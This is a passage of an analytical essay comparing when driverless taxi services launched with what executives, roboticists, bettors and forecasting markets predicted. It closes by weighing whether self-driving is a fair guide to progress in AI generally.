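Four of the five launches fall within 29 months, which suggests a shared technical cause. Cruise and Baidu both started work on self-driving in 2013, four years after Google, yet they followed Waymo's public launch by less than two years. If every company had needed to gather its own experience at the same pace, the gap should have stayed at about four years. The later starters could use deep networks for perception from the beginning, along with better lidar and faster chips, and they could hire engineers with experience in the field. But these inputs improved over a decade, so the cluster is not evidence of a single breakthrough. Tesla, which did not use lidar or detailed maps, launched three years after the others.

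Permits determined the month in which each company started. Cruise began charging for driverless rides when California allowed it, and Baidu began when the two Chinese cities did. Beijing licensed Baidu and Pony.ai on the same day in March 2023, though their software almost certainly did not become ready on the same day. It is less clear why regulators in two countries became willing to issue permits at about the same time. The regulators may have been responding to cars that had become good enough, or to competition between cities and governments that wanted the industry.

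Companies also differ in how much risk they accept, which can shift a launch by years. A company that accepts half the reliability can launch earlier by the time it takes reliability to double. If Cruise accepted between 1.6 and four times Waymo's crash rate, and reliability doubled every year, it could have launched eight months to two years before a company with the same software and Waymo's standards. That difference could account for the gap between Waymo's launch in Phoenix and Cruise's in San Francisco, so we can't infer from the two dates that the companies' cars had reached the same level.

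## What forecasters predicted about driverless cars

Since at least 2010, executives, roboticists and amateur forecasters have been predicting when driverless cars will arrive. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare them with what the companies did.

### Google's leaders

When California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars in September 2012, Sergey Brin said the cars could be safe to use on public streets within five years, according to The World (2016), and commercially available within ten, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). Both forecasts were close. Waymo began driverless testing near Phoenix two months after the five years ran out, and opened its public driverless service there almost two years before the ten years were up. Brin would have been wrong only if he meant cars that people could buy, or a service in most of the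 country.

Chris Urmson, who led the project in 2015, was more optimistic. He hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a license (Brooks 2019). At the end of 2020, the public could ride in driverless cars in one group of suburbs. In the spring of 2019, Urmson, by then running his own company, Aurora, expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. The small deployments arrived within 18 months. But he also forecast tens of thousands of driverless cars within five years, and Waymo had fewer than 4,000 seven years later.

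In 2010, Thrun said deployment was more than eight years away. His forecast was more accurate than Urmson's in 2015, even though the cars Thrun had seen were much worse.

### Elon Musk's promises

Musk has given a new date almost every year. Brooks collected the first four of these promises in 2019 and the last in January 2026:

| Made in | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Owners still had to supervise in 2026 |
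| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Not done by May 2019 |
| 2017 | Owners can sleep while the car drives | about 2019 | Owners still had to watch the road in 2026 |
| 2019 | A million cars that need no human attention | 2020 | None |
| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | end of 2025 | Musk cut the goal to about 60 in November |

From 2015 to 2019, forecasters kept predicting that driverless cars were one or two years away. In 2019 Brooks predicted on Twitter that no driverless Tesla taxis would be carrying the public at the end of 2020, and he was right.

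In June 2025, according to Gizmodo, Musk promoted a bet on the prediction market Polymarket that Tesla would launch a fully driverless taxi service by the end of that month, calling it a "Money-making opportunity." Tesla opened its Austin service in time, but with an employee in each car and only for invited riders. The rules excluded invitation-only services, so bets on Tesla lost (Fortune, 2025). That December, S&P Global (2025) still counted Waymo as the only operator of a paid, fully driverless service.

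This time Musk was wrong by months instead of years. Tesla began removing the employees in January 2026. He had also named six more metropolitan areas for the end of 2025, and by July 2026 Tesla was operating driverless cars in three of them (Dallas, Houston and Miami).

### Rodney Brooks's dated list

Brooks is a former MIT roboticist, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score it every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones about driverless taxis:

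| Event | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First service in a major US city, with fixed pickup points and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Phoenix suburbs, October 2020; San Francisco, June 2022 |
| Services in 10 major cities | 2025 | February 2026 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 cities by November 2026 |
| One major city with pickup and drop-off anywhere | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 |
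| Every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Still open |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about driverless cars that car and technology executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed, and by Brooks's count none had come true.

Brooks has clearly done better than the executives, but his format helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the date he gave, so an event that never happens counts as a success. Three of the five events in the table have happened. He was right about the ten cities, roughly right about the first service, and eight years too pessimistic about pickup anywhere.

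He does not count the last of these as a miss. He scores such cases as "hemming and hawing" because Waymo's cars need remote staff and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. He says that in 2018 "self-driving" meant that nobody helped. He has a point about the wording, but he overestimates how often the cars get help. He wrote in January that such interventions are believed to happen every few miles. That was true of Cruise, but Waymo's California cars go about 200 miles between interventions.

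He also applies the rule unevenly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) agreed to count services with remote staff toward the 50 cities, so they should count for San Francisco too. He then marked the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, because he expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of 2026 and thought it could not quintuple in a year. Waymo has 15, so it would have to more than triple in 2027, which is still very unlikely.

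### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he asked disagreed. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, at 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. He reasoned that seven years is a long time, and that people are too confident that today's limitations will last.

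Christiano lost the bet. At the July 2023 deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified. Even a generous count, which included cities where Cruise had announced a service but not opened it, reached only eight of the ten cities needed. Waymo opened in its tenth city in February 2026, 31 months late. Reaching ten cities took about ten years, rather than the seven and a half or so that Christiano had allowed.

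Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30–40%. He also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%, because the date depended on so many events nobody could foresee, including a pandemic that set back ride-hailing. The arithmetic supports his view that one lost bet proves little. A skeptic who said 10% gave the actual outcome a 90% chance, and Christiano gave it 40%, so the result favors the skeptic by only 2.25 to one. Losing a dozen such bets is hardly stronger evidence, since they all depended on the same events.

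When Christiano conceded, he made a new forecast, with a median of 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, or January 2026. Waymo reached ten in February 2026 if San José counts separately from San Francisco, and otherwise in April, when it opened in Nashville. (Orlando is too small to count.) Several of these services began by invitation, and counting only cities where anyone could ride probably moves the date to between August and October. Even by that count, he missed by less than a year. He also said he would repeat the original bet at even odds with a deadline of July 2028, and he would have won more than two years early.

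A stricter version required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Christiano's median for that was 3.5 years, or January 2027, and Waymo will almost certainly miss that date. Its newest cities have service areas of 50 or 60 square miles, and its cars aren't driving on freeways in any city. Christiano didn't claim much precision. Within a minute of posting the two medians, he raised the first by six months and the second by a year.

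### Forecasting sites

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander graded forecasts he had made in 2018 for 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *Longbets series* (2020) asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024, and *Long bet rerun* (2024) asked the same question for May 2029. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025) and Manifold's *How many top-50 US metros will Waymo serve* were about Waymo's expansion.

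| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can hail a self-driving car in one US city by 2023 | 80% (in 2018) | Yes, October 2020 |
| The same in five of the ten largest cities by 2023 | 30% (in 2018) | No, February 2026 |
| Driverless cars in Las Vegas by May 2024 | 1% (final) | No |
| Waymo in six or seven metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 | 83% (final) | Yes |
| Driverless cars in Las Vegas by May 2029 | 85% (in 2025) | Waymo opened in September 2026 |
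| Waymo in 9 to 16 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas at the end of 2026 | 40% | 16 in November 2026 |

Forecasters revise their probabilities until a question closes, when the answer is often obvious, so earlier probabilities are a harder test. On Manifold's *How many cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?*, traders first favored four or five metropolitan areas, at 45%, and later six or seven. In the market for the end of 2026, they once gave a 33% chance to eight or fewer, but Waymo reached twice that many. Forecasts from before 2020 mostly overestimated progress, while these more recent ones slightly underestimated it.

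The expected wait also shrank as time passed. In January 2025, the median forecast for the Metaculus question *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020) was December 2026, 23 months away. Ten months later, it was October 2026, 11 months away. The wait Musk predicted never got shorter.

Bettors have argued as much about definitions as about driving. Good Judgment Open had to rule that San José is a separate metropolitan area from San Francisco. Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* excluded services with remote human drivers, and traders disagreed about whether that ruled out the Chinese services. Atwood, in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, avoided the problem by setting a very strict standard. He bet the programmer John Carmack $10,000 that no car able to drive itself in all conditions (Level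 5) would be commercially available in the ten largest US cities by January 2030. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so expanding its service would not win Carmack the bet.

### Why the early dates were too early

Urmson, Musk and Christiano all underestimated how long driverless cars would take, though Urmson and Musk had far more information. They could not predict a date from flawless demonstrations, because nobody had good figures for how fast reliability doubles or how reliable a car must be before a company will remove the driver.

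Modest uncertainty about how many doublings the cars needed and how long each would take produces a wide range of dates. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster in 2015 believed the cars needed 7 to 13 more doublings, each taking one to two years. The wait could then be anywhere from 7 to 26 years. The middle guesses, ten doublings at 18 months each, give 15 years, with more room for delay than for an early arrival. The forecaster did not know enough to confidently predict two years, or five.

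A forecast of when driverless service will reach its first city also does little to predict when it will reach its tenth. Alexander allowed for this in 2018 by estimating an 80% chance of service in one city by 2023, but only a 30% chance of service in five of the ten largest. Waymo took more than five years to expand its public driverless service from one city to ten, because it needed permits, cars, money and better software.

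The public record probably exaggerates how optimistic people were. Christiano found that most people in technology thought a 50% chance was too high in 2016, and the three he asked who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He traces the reputation for extreme optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Investors could reasonably put billions into companies with a modest chance of success, and doubters had no reason to publicize their views.

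### Mistaking a slow period for the end

When Bloomberg wrote in late 2022 that self-driving cars were going nowhere after $100 billion of spending (recounted in Brooks 2023), Waymo had been giving the public driverless rides near Phoenix for two years. Ford and Volkswagen had just closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion on it. Less than a year after the article, California let Waymo sell driverless rides across San Francisco.

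After Cruise's suspension, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) made the same mistake, describing skeptics as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order covered only Cruise, and Waymo's monthly rides in California more than quadrupled between December 2023 and August 2024.

Brooks made a similar error about Tesla. On January 1, 2026, he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service," and that its planned car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Tesla began driverless rides three weeks later and put the car without a steering wheel into service before the end of the year. Musk had been missing his own dates for ten years, which was a good reason to distrust the next one but weak evidence about how far the software had come.

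Optimists and pessimists both mistook visible signs for the cars' actual driving ability. Optimists saw a flawless demonstration and thought the work was nearly finished, while pessimists saw flat ride counts and bankrupt competitors and thought progress had stopped.

### Whether driving is a guide to the rest of AI

Karpathy and Lee both treat self-driving as a warning to people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. Lee wrote in January 2025 that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when he had been too optimistic. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving is "nowhere near done," because the cars are few, not yet economical, and still dependent on people out of sight. He expects serious software work to be like driving, because one bad line of code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He considers a coding system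 that works 90% of the time to have only its first "nine" of reliability.

Brooks argued in 2019 that any AI with the full range of human abilities could drive a car, so it could not arrive before self-driving cars did. Urmson expected self-driving cars to take 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that general AI was at least that far away. The logic is sound, but Urmson's figure is the wrong one to use, because he was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread over the country's roads, which depends on factories and laws as well as intelligence. An AI can also transform mathematics or programming without being able to drive.

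Christiano replies that driving is an unusual job because most minutes are easy, but the driver must not fail in the rare difficult ones and has no chance to stop and check. Software engineers can test their work before anyone relies on it, and in many jobs the exceptional moments are opportunities, so missing one does little harm. He adds that evolution has made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving may be harder for a machine than engineering or science. Still, he concluded from his lost bets that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest.

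A car must also carry its own computer. By one rough estimate, Tesla's driving chip uses less than 1% of the battery on a long drive. A chip that used ten times the power would reduce the car's range by about 6%, and one that used a hundred times the power would reduce it severely. Chatbot developers have not faced this limit and have made their models much larger. Waymo partly gets around the limit by training large models outside the car and distilling them into small ones.

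The forecasts about AI in general have recently gone wrong in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found nearly all too slow. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, did worst along with the general public. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, a far better record than that of the car executives on Brooks's list. Some of Todd's examples:

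| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

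Todd blames part of his error on how steady proportional growth in reliability looks flat and then steep. If a test score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same trend would later take it from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not to 12%.

These results make driving a weaker general guide, particularly for work that someone can check easily. An AI can try a proof a thousand times and keep the one that works, but a car has to get through each intersection on its first attempt. The revenue figures also weaken Lee's comparison, because customers are paying for AI on a large scale, which they were not doing for driverless cars in 2018. Much of that revenue, however, comes from tools that help people who remain in charge, as FSD does for Tesla owners.

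Karpathy's warning is more convincing for jobs in which the AI works alone and a mistake has serious consequences, and Todd's evidence is much less informative about those jobs. He notes that most forecasters, including himself, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right about that.
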